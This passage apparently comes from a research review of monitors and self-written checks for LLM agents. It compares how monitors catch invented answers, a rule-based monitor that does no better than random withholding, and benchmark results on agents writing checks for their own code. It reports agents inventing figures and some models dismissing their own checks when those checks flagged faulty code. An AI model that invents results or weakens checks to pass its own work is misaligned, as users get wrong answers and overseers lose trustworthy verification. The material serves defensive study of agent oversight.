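|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Invention | 17.3% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 33.0% | 31.9% |

An earlier version used a language model to judge whether the answer was invented. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of right ones. The model didn't have the correct answer and couldn't verify the result, so it was largely judging plausibility. A program can check whether a number appears in the tools' output without judging whether the number is plausible.

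The new version rejects an answer only when none of the main values appears in the tools' output, so an answer that combines a real figure with an invented one can still pass. With incomplete data, the invention rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor never acted in 224 of those 324 runs, because no error had appeared. Recalculating the revenue from half a table would give the same wrong total of $32,000 anyway.

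The effect also varied by model. The two Llama agents' rate of correct answers rose by about 20 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by 5.7 points. Haiku also invented answers less often, by 6.9 points. The supervisor was a stronger model than any of the agents, and Kaynar and colleagues didn't test it without the final checks, so some of the improvement may come from the supervisor's advice rather than from checking the answers.

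### A monitor no better than chance

Gurram tested a monitor that follows fixed rules and needs much less computation, taking about seven microseconds per run. It withholds the agent's answer after a second tool error or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned.

Withholding answers at random also reduces the number of wrong answers that reach users, so Gurram compared the monitor with random withholding at the same rate. On 475 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the agent without a monitor was wrong 70% of the time. The monitor withheld 186 answers, of which 100 were wrong, fewer than the roughly 130 expected from random selection.

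Some of this shortfall may be due to variation between runs, since Gurram ran the agent separately with and without the monitor. But the trial did not show that the monitor could pick out wrong answers. The monitor had looked useful in an earlier comparison because the scoring method often misjudged which answers were right.

The rule about numbers often withheld good answers because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. The rule about tool errors worked better in the earlier scoring, but it rarely applied once the harness showed the agent which arguments each tool accepted.

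The monitor also couldn't detect the two failures that Gurram studied most closely. A call with a wrong but valid argument returns real numbers without an error, and an answer invented without any tool call leaves no tool output to compare it with. Gurram suggests comparing each call's arguments with the user's request, which could catch a wrong argument.

Kaynar and colleagues' monitor may have done better because it looks only for the main values and lets the agent revise a rejected answer. The share of correct answers rose, so withholding answers can't fully explain the results. However, the two trials used different tasks and agents, and Kaynar and colleagues deliberately introduced faults, which gave their monitor more errors to correct.

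### Checks that agents write themselves

People wrote the rules for all the monitors described so far. An agent might have to write its own checks for a new program feature, using a description of what the code should do. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 291 requirements from 13 Python projects. The agent received one requirement, the project and a reference version of the code, then wrote a check and a set of inputs to try.

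One requirement, from the astronomy package astropy, is that a function must raise a `TypeError` for any input other than `None`, a string or a cosmology object. The faulty version also accepts numbers, and the project's own tests missed this because none of them used a number as input. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a check that requires a `TypeError` for every forbidden input and nothing for permitted ones, so it doesn't reject versions that handle permitted inputs differently.

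Zhong and colleagues called a check faithful if it rejected the faulty version and accepted every correct one they tried. The last two columns below come from a subset of 100 requirements. In the last column, the agent received the faulty version as its reference without being told it was faulty.

| Agent's model | Fault detected | Correct code rejected | Faithful | Faithful, correct reference | Faithful, faulty reference |
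|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | 65% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | 52% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | 52% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | 68% | 39% |

No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the requirements. The main problem was that the checks tested for things the requirement didn't mention, often because the agent had copied a detail of the reference code. Some checks also missed faults. Zhong and colleagues retested those they could, using inputs known to expose the fault. For three of the four agents, most of the retested checks still missed it, so better inputs would not have fixed them.

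The faulty-reference test most closely resembles an agent checking its own work, because the agent's code may contain the mistake that the check is supposed to find. When their checks rejected the faulty code, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually treated the check as wrong. Claude's detection rate fell from 66% to 33%, and GLM's fell from 75% to 44%. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually treated the code as wrong and detected almost as many faults as before, but their checks rejected the original correct version much more often.

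Zhong and colleagues kept only faults that had passed the project's existing tests, so these faults were harder to find than ordinary ones. Agents' checks may therefore fail less often in everyday work. The results still show that an agent's check of its own code is weak evidence that the code meets the requirement, particularly if the agent wrote the check after reading the code.

### What the checks cost and miss

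The costs below aren't directly comparable, because some apply to a single call and others to a whole run or requirement.

| Check | Cost | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 1.5 ms per call (median) | Missing files, modules and names | False beliefs about what existing code does |
| Hybrid-WM | A trained network; about 20% more tokens in live trials on its main tasks | Changes that only the agent or only the network predicts | Mistakes that both share; disagreement over success or failure |
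| Checking before a retry | A read of the records after each unclear reply; a hand-written check for each action | Actions that have already taken effect | Effects that the check omits or that aren't visible yet |
| Kaynar and colleagues' monitor | 6.4 model calls per run | Unsupported values and wrong arithmetic | Totals calculated from incomplete data |
| Gurram's monitor | 7 microseconds per run | Repeated tool errors | Valid calls with the wrong arguments; results invented without a tool call |
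| Checks written by agents | $0.43 to $1.79 per requirement | 65% to 82% of the planted faults | Requirements that the agent misreads or replaces with details of the code |

Speed matters most for checks that run before every call. StateMirror took 63 milliseconds per check on average, much longer than its median because a few checks were slow. That adds about three seconds to a run of 50 calls, but StateMirror saved 19 seconds per run on average. Qwen3.7 Plus, the most accurate language-model judge by F1 score, took 26 seconds per call on average, or about 22 minutes for 50 calls. That delay would be far too long for routine file reads but could be worthwhile before an agent deletes a folder or buys a non-refundable ticket.
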